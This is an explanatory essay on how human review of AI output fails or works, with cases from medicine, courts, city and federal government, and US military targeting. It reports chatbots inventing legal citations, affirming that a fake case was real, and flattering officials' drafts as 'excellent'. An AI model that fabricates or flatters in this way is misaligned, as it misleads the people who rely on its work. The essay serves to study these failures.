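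A fall of six points in a few months is large, and these were experienced doctors. But the study was observational, so the patients examined before and after may have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres, such as how busy they were. It also doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill or were just paying less attention. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may look less hard when there is no box, and might recover quickly. The same figure may not apply to doctors who use chatbots, since finding a growth on a video is a very different skill from working out a diagnosis.

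### An audit without records

In trials, researchers know which advice was wrong, but hospitals often don't even know which advice came from an AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large national health system, gives staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined how clinicians use them.

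The inspectors found 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for drafting clinical notes and 17 for summarising a patient's care. The department already had a separate tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed that tool as "high-impact", which requires testing before use, continued monitoring and extra human oversight. It did not class the chatbots that way, although most of the shared clinical prompts were also for drafting notes.

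VA leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. One said the guidance was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text, such as the record of a patient's visit.

In practice, this left safety largely to the clinician who read the draft. The department could not tell how well that worked, because it could not measure how often clinicians used the chatbots or identify afterwards which records an AI had helped to write. The inspectors searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. There may have been no harm to report, but the system also had no category for AI, and a safety manager who filed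 a report under what happened to the patient might never have learned that a chatbot wrote the note.

The inspectors cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were serious. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch because nothing on the page points to them. A clinician who remembers the appointment may notice an invented symptom but would have to go back to the transcript to find a missing allergy.

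The inspectors did this kind of checking in their own work. They used Copilot Chat to go through interviews and documents, with prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and then compared its output with the originals.

VA OIG did not identify any patient harmed by a chatbot, and did not test the accuracy of the department's notes. It asked the department to define which clinical uses are permissible, to consider the high-impact safeguards for chatbots, and to include AI in its safety monitoring. The department set April 2027 as the target for all three. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) reports that the department's top AI official had already announced his departure in March, and that the under secretary who signed the response resigned effective 6 July. The article also corrects a widely repeated claim that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots.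 That number seems to come from adding the active users of two online discussion groups.

### Citations that nobody looked up

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyer in New York, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited six court decisions that did not exist. The court fined Schwartz, who told the judge that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of super search engine and had not realised it could invent cases.

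He tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. Like asking "Are you sure?", this did not verify the case. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the decisions it cited. The airline's lawyers couldn't find those decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Many similar cases followed. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, and it had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many involve people who represented themselves. The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because it includes only fabrications that someone caught, and nobody counts the sound filings.

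Courts could deal with this under an existing principle. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The judge in *Mata* wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or to certify that a person has checked the citations.

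This check is quick. If looking up a case takes two minutes, Schwartz could have checked all six in 12. Lawyers probably skip it for several reasons. An invented citation looks like a real one, with plausible parties, a court and a page number, so nothing on the page prompts doubt. A lawyer who has looked up 50 citations and found them all sound gains little by checking the 51st. And when two people share the work, each can assume that the other has done the check, as LoDuca apparently did.

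Fines make skipping the check more expensive, which should help if people weigh effort against reward, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue. But fines mostly target citations of cases that don't exist, because those are easy to prove. A model can also cite a real decision that doesn't support the argument, much like the passages that misled doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues. To catch that, the lawyer has to read the decision.

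## Government offices and the rules that require human review

Unlike a lawyer who cites an invented case, a city official who drafts a law with a chatbot may have no opponent with a strong reason to check the work. Once the council passes the law, everyone in the city has to follow it.

### Kingsland's data-centre ordinance

Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), an investigation by Steven Hsieh, describes how this happened in Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. Lee Spell, the city manager since 2014, gave Hsieh his ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026. Spell had a free account, and OpenAI usually reserves its most advanced reasoning models for paying customers.

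In late 2025 Spell began hearing talk of a data centre, and Kingsland had no building standards for one. He found regulations that DeKalb County, also in Georgia, was considering. On 23 December he gave them to ChatGPT with the prompt "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the final text, including the preamble and the standards for water and noise. On 9 March 2026 the council passed the ordinance 3-0, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member praised the work and admitted they didn't know who had done it.

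Much of the ordinance seemed sensible. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reports that it kept major data centres in industrial zones, usually at least 500 feet from residential ones. It also limited noise and required closed-loop cooling, which reuses water.

Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) summarises the problems Hsieh found, which came out later. The ordinance allowed large data centres in "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland's code has no such zone. The ordinance also let the city manager waive the cooling requirement. The city had not held a public hearing, which Georgia law requires before a zoning decision, though Spell maintains that the city may not have needed one.

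Within two weeks of the vote, a businessman named Kirk Tovey applied to the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. In April, Spell met Emily Floore of the group St. Marys Riverkeeper and learned about the missing hearing. Later that day, while writing a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

The commander of a nearby naval submarine base urged the city to hold off on Tovey's request, and Tovey withdrew it. The Current (2026) reports that Spell then recommended a moratorium on data centres. In a public notice, he apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the council later rescinded the ordinance.

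In much the same way, Kingsland adopted an ordinance on backflow, which is dirty water running back into the mains. ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, add a resolution setting fees and write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" to each offer, and two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge, and did not recognise another fee.

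### What the review missed

Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city uses a draft as written if it needs no editing, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Both statements could be true. Some of the ChatGPT sessions lasted only three minutes, but the transcripts wouldn't show whether someone reviewed the drafts afterwards, and 76 days passed between the first data-centre draft and the vote.

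The review evidently did not include comparing the zones in the ordinance with those in the city code. Both "heavy industrial" and an annual fee of $25 look normal in a zoning law, so rereading the draft would not have exposed either as an error.

Spell and the council had at least seven chances to get a different result.

| Moment | What happened | A check or question that could have changed it |
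|---|---|---|
| The first prompt | Spell asked for DeKalb's proposal to be turned into a Kingsland ordinance | "Which parts of this proposal don't fit the attached Kingsland zoning code?" |
| The draft | It named a zone that Kingsland doesn't have | Looking up each zone in the code |
| The waiver | It gave the city manager power to lift the cooling requirement | "Who gains discretion under this draft?", with the answer put to the council |
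| Before the vote | The city held no hearing | Asking a lawyer what the city must do before adopting the ordinance |
| The vote | A council member didn't know who had written the text | Asking who wrote it, and what they had checked it against |
| The April email | Spell asked for wording that wouldn't suggest a breach | "Did we break the law, and how do we put it right?" |
| The water fees | Spell accepted ChatGPT's offer to write a fee resolution | Showing the fees to the superintendent |

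The hearing would probably have helped the most. Georgia's zoning law requires at least 15 days' public notice, and Spell had 76 days. Residents would have read the draft with interests and knowledge that neither he nor ChatGPT had, and he learned of the procedural problem in a meeting with an outsider. Unlike the other items in the table, the waiver isn't necessarily a mistake, because a city may want an official who can make exceptions. But the council should have decided knowingly whether to give an official that power.

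The April prompt is the one that drew attention, and its question was indeed about how the answer would sound. In fairness to Spell, people often ask for help making an email less self-incriminating, and the city published an apology within weeks.

It is harder to tell how much of this resulted from using ChatGPT. Local governments have long copied one another's laws, and a manager could have copied the same zone using a word processor. The phrase may have come from DeKalb, which does have a heavy industrial district. Officials also make procedural mistakes without AI. GPB (2025), Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that Jones County had rescinded its own data-centre ordinances because it might not have passed them legally, and no one appears to have attributed that problem to a chatbot.

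Using ChatGPT removed work that could have exposed a mismatch between the two places' zoning. Someone adapting DeKalb's rules by hand has to find the Kingsland equivalent of each DeKalb zone, and would have found none for "heavy industrial". Reviewing a finished draft doesn't require that search. WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) reports that DeKalb spent about a year on its proposed regulations, then rejected them unanimously in June 2026. That doesn't prove the rules were bad, since residents who opposed data centres altogether had spoken against them. But Kingsland had adopted a version of the proposal while DeKalb was still debating it.

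### Who hands over their logs

Kingsland is famous because Spell cooperated with a records request. Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. Some refused on grounds of legal privilege, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Only Kingsland supplied a full history. An official who hands over everything might be more careless than average, more honest, or less well advised by lawyers. So the case shows in detail how an AI draft can become law without an effective check, but it gives almost no evidence of how often that happens.

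AI use in government is common enough that Kingsland is unlikely to be unique. More than 40% of US public-sector employees used AI for work in 2025, according to Gallup survey figures cited by Transformer. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees using AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions.

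The other large set of logs comes from Washington state. In *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) draws on thousands of pages of conversations, mostly from Bellingham and Everett. He had asked nearly a dozen cities for logs, and these two responded fastest and most fully. Their logs include no conversations from elected officials, although Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said she had used ChatGPT and Claude. She had not been logged in, so nothing was saved, and she considered the work "transitory".

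These logs show more checking than the Kingsland story does. Staff noticed when ChatGPT made up passenger figures for Bellingham's airport, cited a state law that doesn't exist, and referred a finance official to an imaginary document. One Everett employee asked it to find the main themes in public comments on the city's long-term development plan, and it reported significant concern about the pace of growth. The employee had read the 29 comments, thought most of them supported more housing, and asked whether the analysis was correct. ChatGPT said it would redo it. Asking ChatGPT whether it is correct is a poor test on its own, but this employee already had an answer from reading the comments.

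Everett later adopted updates to the plan that included long passages from ChatGPT, and the published documents don't appear to contain factual errors. Mayor Cassie Franklin said she wasn't worried because so many people oversee the plan, but that is a good reason only if those people check different things.

In one request in the logs, an employee uploaded a draft law on tenant protections and asked ChatGPT which policy questions the city should consider. This is a good example of using a chatbot without handing over the decision. ChatGPT was less useful for criticism. It called reports "excellent" and "well-crafted", and described a zoning policy for a low-income neighbourhood as "thoughtfully designed".

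Letters raise a different problem, since they may contain nothing to get wrong. Franklin sent a member of Congress a letter supporting a bill on police drones. ChatGPT had written the entire letter from a three-sentence prompt by someone in her administration, and she couldn't remember whether her staff had told her. Lund said that she reads AI drafts all the way through, changes a word or two, and feels that the result is "my word". This seems fair enough for a letter backing a tribe's grant application, because the decision that matters is whether to back it. The drone letter is more doubtful, because a member of Congress who receives arguments from a mayor will assume that she, or at least somebody in her office, found them persuasive.

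In its July 2024 guidance, Everett asked staff to label AI-generated material that they released for public policy decisions. State guidance also favoured labels. Sanford found no labels in the records he reviewed. Lund doubted that labels would be needed in the long run because AI is becoming so common.

This kind of secrecy dates back to the first uses of ChatGPT in lawmaking. In 2023 a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a proposal about stolen water meters and submitted it unchanged. His colleagues passed it before he told them that ChatGPT had written it, according to *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023). In Haines, Alaska, two assembly members openly used Google's Gemini to draft industrial regulations. *Use AI to draft Assembly regs?* (Steinfeld, 2025) describes other people there questioning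 errors in the document while it was still a proposal. Colleagues still have to find the errors themselves, but if they know that AI was used, they know that they may need to look.

### Federal rules and invented references

A US federal agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments, respond to the significant ones and explain its final choice. Courts can strike the rule down if the explanation is inadequate, and they judge the rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The law therefore requires something close to decision agency, because the agency has to give its reasons and show that it could have responded to an objection.

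AI can now produce most of those documents. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation, whose rules help keep aircraft flying safely, planned to have Gemini draft regulations. A presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and the department's top lawyer said that rules need only be "good enough". *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concerns that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

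Drafting a rule with AI isn't obviously worse than giving the job to a junior lawyer. Commenters can still find errors in a public proposal, which is more scrutiny than Kingsland's ordinance got. That check becomes much weaker if the agency also uses AI to summarise the comments. Everett's 29 comments show how this can fail, because a summary that reverses what people wrote looks just like an accurate one. Officials can also use a model to write reasons for a decision they have already made on other grounds, and a court would have trouble telling those reasons from the real ones.

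Human review is easier to test in official reports, because readers can check whether a cited source exists. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited seven sources that apparently did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, named as an author of one, said she hadn't written it. The White House blamed formatting and issued a corrected version. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker left by OpenAI's software, so a chatbot had probably supplied at least part of the list.

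Later that year, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay the Australian government part of its fee of about A$440,000. A university researcher, Christopher Rudge, had found invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment in Deloitte's report, which assessed a computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used GPT-4o. The government department said that the recommendations still stood, which is little reassurance because it implies that they never depended on the references that were removed.

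In both cases, outsiders checked the work after publication. A department that pays a consultant may assume the consultant has already checked the work, and rely on that instead of doing its own review. These cases, like the court filings with invented citations, are known only because someone caught them, and others may have gone unnoticed.

### European rules on human review

The best-known European rules on human review were written mainly for decisions about individuals, such as whether to approve a loan or a welfare claim. They would not have covered an ordinance like Kingsland's, even in a European city.

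Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

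Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee rubber-stamp each decision. European data protection regulators rejected this in their guidance. They said the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal.

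Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about the design of the system. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring people, assessing welfare claims and policing. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
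- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

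Most of this list describes what the overseer should be able to do, and none of it requires them to catch any particular share of errors. An agency could comply by training its staff about automation bias, although training did not stop wrong advice from misleading the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

In 2026, the EU agreed to amendments that delayed these duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make many of their older systems comply.

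Article 50 of the Act is more relevant to Kingsland. It requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An official like Spell, who reports that every document gets human review, might never have to label anything. The exemption makes sense for a newspaper whose editors check its stories, but in an office where reviewers only read a page that looks fine, it removes a warning that might have led someone else to check.

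### American requirements and the paper trail

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They must also train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight, and give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements and were supposed to stop using systems that didn't meet them, although a senior official can grant waivers.

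Unlike Article 22, the memorandum can apply even when a person makes the final decision, so adding a human sign-off doesn't by itself exempt a system. But agencies still classify their own systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, left its general chatbots out of this class even though clinicians used them to draft notes. The memorandum also doesn't bind cities, and Kingsland had no documented AI policy of its own.

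These reviews can be examined later only if someone keeps a record of them. Federal law defines records broadly enough to include a chatbot conversation about public business, if it is worth keeping as evidence of what the agency did or decided. The National Archives, which sets the retention rules, lets agencies delete routine messages and other short-lived material. Agencies can also delete working files they used only to create a later record, unless those files are needed as evidence of decision-making.

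That test separates the logs fairly well. Officials can delete a request to make an email friendlier. The prompt that turned DeKalb's proposal into Kingsland's ordinance and the three times Spell typed "yes" are evidence of how the city made its law. Georgia's records law governs Spell's logs and Washington's governs Lund's, but the distinction is useful anywhere. Without a record of how an ordinance was made, readers can't tell from the final text whether the official spent three minutes or three months on it.

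San José, California, goes further in its *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines*, making employees responsible for anything they create with AI and telling them to cite it, record each use on a form and keep a separate account for city work. Separate accounts would have prevented the gap in Bellingham. The form may be less useful, because people can fill in any log from habit, like the operators Bainbridge warned about who write down numbers without noticing them.

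An agency can keep a record of its AI use and still withhold it from the public. In the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), the lawyer Steve Zansberg describes several refusals. The Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld prompts and replies it had used in making policy, citing a privilege for internal deliberation. Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's chatbot conversations on similar grounds. Texas's transportation department released many of its employees' conversations. As of September 2026, no court had published a ruling on whether such conversations are accessible under public records laws.

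Zansberg argues that the public is entitled to know the prompts, just as it is entitled to know which people helped to shape a policy. Without the Washington and Kingsland logs, there would be very little public evidence about how officials use chatbots. But the privilege covering internal deliberations exists so that officials can suggest bad ideas to one another without embarrassment, and an official can still be embarrassed by what they typed to a chatbot. Someone who expects every prompt to appear in a newspaper may stop asking for the best arguments against their own plan, or may log out before asking. A reasonable compromise might be to keep everything, release the prompts that produced adopted text, and protect exploratory ones for a few years.

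### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials have discretion to overrule an algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement, for example through explanations or training.

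He first claims that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. They defer to wrong outputs and overrule right ones, and explanations and training don't reliably help. He therefore also claims that requiring this oversight gives false comfort. An agency can adopt a faulty or unjust system, point to the official who signs each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. The managers who bought the system and the company that sold it escape most of the responsibility.

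From 2014, Poland's job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100, partly because they were short of time and afraid of their supervisors. Such a low rate suggests that clerks weren't seriously reconsidering each case, though it could also mean that the scores were good. Poland abandoned the system after its constitutional court ruled against it.

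Green would require an agency to show why an algorithm is appropriate at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then get to review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

The experiments and trials published since 2022 mostly support Green's first claim, but there are exceptions. Links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and Swedish radiologists found more cancers when software selected which mammograms needed two readers. So people can oversee some systems under some arrangements. This fits Green's proposal quite well, because an agency whose arrangement works would have evidence to present.

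Defenders of the existing rules reply that a reviewer with the power to reverse a decision gives a person who has lost their benefits someone to persuade. This helps even if the reviewer misses most errors unprompted, since the person affected can often point out the mistake. Defenders also argue that mandatory review makes automation more expensive, which discourages agencies from automating decisions they can't afford to supervise. They add that holding a junior official somewhat accountable may be better than holding no one accountable.

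Green's alternative also depends on people paying attention. Kingsland's elected council members voted on the text in public, which is something like democratic approval, but they didn't know what they were approving. An agency's report on its oversight could also be approved without being understood, and a chatbot might have written it.

It seems best to keep the right to human review but stop treating a reviewer's presence as proof that the system is safe. Neither Article 14 nor M-25-21 requires agencies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. An agency could do this by adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch, along with how many sound decisions they make worse. If they caught only one error in ten, the agency would know that its safeguard was very weak.

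### When there is nobody to do the reviewing

Both sides of this argument assume that an agency has reviewers. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, questioned that assumption at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he called a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". In his view, agencies would have to let AI tools do the work and report back.

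Rojas would give each AI agent a minimal role and minimal privileges. He would let agents work without a person only in an agency with a good risk-management framework, a proper analysis of its networks, and a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. The agency would also monitor its networks and tools continuously and follow "zero-trust" principles, under which a system must prove it is authorised each time it requests access, even from inside the network. Rojas called for national regulation of AI and partly disagreed with what he described as the administration's view that companies should have free rein.

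These are sound ways to limit the damage an agent can do to a network, but they do little to show whether its work is correct. An agent allowed only to read one file and write to another can't leak the department's data, but it can still misread a farmer's application and record a refusal. Rojas was speaking as a security official, and his safeguards are better suited to security than to decisions about people.

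Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event and supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared careless use of AI to giving a gun to a child, and said that whoever does so is "still responsible for the consequences". He also thought AI could make existing security defences meaningless. His point about responsibility is hard to dispute, but holding people responsible doesn't provide the staff to carry out reviews.

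Other officials described partial substitutes. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only particular models and monitors them continuously. The National Institutes of Health is building a common system for deploying AI that incorporates the agency's policies. The State Department now teaches new foreign service officers which tools they can use and how they should not use them.

Staff cuts can leave an agency with human review in name only. If a hypothetical benefits agency makes 50,000 decisions a year with AI, reviewing each one for ten minutes takes about 8,300 hours, or five full-time employees. If cuts leave one employee, that person has two minutes per decision, which is enough to read the AI's summary and sign it but not to open the applicant's file.

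The remaining employee could instead spend half an hour on each of 3,400 decisions chosen at random. If 2% of the agency's decisions are wrong and the employee notices every error, this would measure the error rate to within about half a percentage point. The agency would learn whether the system was getting worse, and for which kinds of applicant. But about 930 people a year would receive a wrong decision that nobody had reviewed. Their only check would be an appeal, which would work only if the letter gave the real grounds for the decision and someone at the agency had time to read their reply.

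## Case reports from war and national leadership

A commander usually can't undo an attack, whereas a benefits agency that wrongly refuses a claim can still pay it after an appeal. Armed forces also work in secret, so most of what outsiders know about their use of AI comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN revealed a near-miss from that spring, during the US war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe an intelligence report, circulated across the US military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Four people told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another person said military aircraft were in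 the air.

Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

All of this comes from unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government.

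Other outlets gave conflicting accounts. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, an analyst discovers the problem. In The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the analyst, not the chatbot, misidentifies the cargo. CNN's own text, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), resolves both conflicts. The chatbot made the identification, and "officials dug deeper into the report". AI also formatted the finding as what CNN called "a standard intelligence report", a phrase quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026).

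| Step | What happened | Who could trace the claim to its source |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo list | Anyone with access to that intelligence |
| Question | An analyst put it to a chatbot | The analyst |
| Answer | The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear | The analyst, but only by working back through the separate sources |
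| Formatting | The analyst had AI turn the finding into a standard report | Probably nobody who saw only the report |
| Circulation | The report spread through the military, which prepared to board the ship | Nobody, unless they went back to the analyst or the original intelligence |
| Check | Officials examined the report and found the error | The officials |

The chatbot's answer made the claim harder to trace to its sources, and the formatting hid the remaining information about them. Suppose, hypothetically, that the manifest listed vacuum pumps, an intercepted call mentioned an Iranian buyer, and a public website explained that such pumps can help to enrich uranium. All three could be true without showing that the ship carried parts for a weapon. An analyst could judge how weak the connection is by seeing the three facts separately, but not by reading only the sentence "the ship is carrying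 nuclear components".

Officers had some reason to trust the format. US intelligence standards tell analysts to describe how good their sources are and to separate evidence from judgement, so a finished report normally suggests that somebody has done this. A chatbot can produce the same format when nobody has. Schuler (2026) makes a similar point about the report's familiar appearance in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Wide circulation didn't help, because officers who all rely on the same sentence are not reviewing it independently.

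The claim was also about something very rare, and a model that is right about almost every case can still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose that analysts run 10,000 ship manifests through a model and that one ship really is carrying nuclear components. The model flags that ship, along with one in a thousand of the others. It is right about 99.9% of the ships, but about ten of its 11 alarms are false. The military may have had other reasons to suspect the ship in the actual case, which would make an alarm more credible.

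The analyst could have checked the answer by finding the suspicious items on the manifest and asking a weapons specialist what they were. Rephrasing the question as "What ordinary cargo would fit these entries?" would also have been useful.

The episode can fairly count as a success for human review because officials caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, but they caught it only after aircraft were in the air. If they looked harder only because the target was Chinese, they might have missed a similar error about a less sensitive ship.

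One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", but that is hard to judge. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that US special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized Chinese-made parts bound for Iran. They let the ship continue, and no war with China followed. Boarding a Chinese vessel during a war, because of a false claim about nuclear weapons, would probably have been more dangerous.

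### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. Most of the dead were children. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the Pentagon's initial investigation pointed to US forces and an intelligence error. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

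The school building was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times found that a wall separating the two had appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American reporting by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

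An American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the change in 2019, but the note had no effect. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. When the war began, officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report quoted by Futurism.

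Something very similar happened without AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government said its planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office and that their databases still had the embassy at its old address. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that later reviews missed the mistake partly because they relied on those same databases. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

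### AI's part in the strike

The American military used AI to choose targets in Iran through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said Maven identified priority targets and helped to choose weapons. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, add that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven.

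AI's role in this strike is much harder to determine. In March the evidence pointed away from AI. Officials told the New York Times that the bombing was ultimately "human error", regardless of what the inquiry found about software. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited sources who blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists long before a war. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* noted that the military had not necessarily used Maven's Claude-powered tools for this attack.

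In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished review. Officials involved in the review now named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence and old images. According to CCTV's summary, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

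Some coverage went further than this evidence allows. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI as a cause, although the article also lists outdated intelligence, old images and staff cuts.

According to the best-supported account, an old database entry described a school as a military site, and nobody corrected it before the strike. Unnamed officials claim that Maven recommended the site and that staff trusted it to catch outdated data, which could well be true. Nobody has shown publicly that a language model chose the school, or that the strike would not have happened without AI. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

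If the September account is right, the staff's mistake was a case of automation bias. They also seem to have relied on Maven for a check that its maker didn't think it provided, so the staff and the company each left checking the data to someone else.

The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether anyone started it for the school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

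AI might have caught this mistake if someone had designed it to. Some targeting experts told the newspaper that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. That would be real verification, but it would also cause false alarms, because public maps contain errors and an enemy could label an arms depot as a school.

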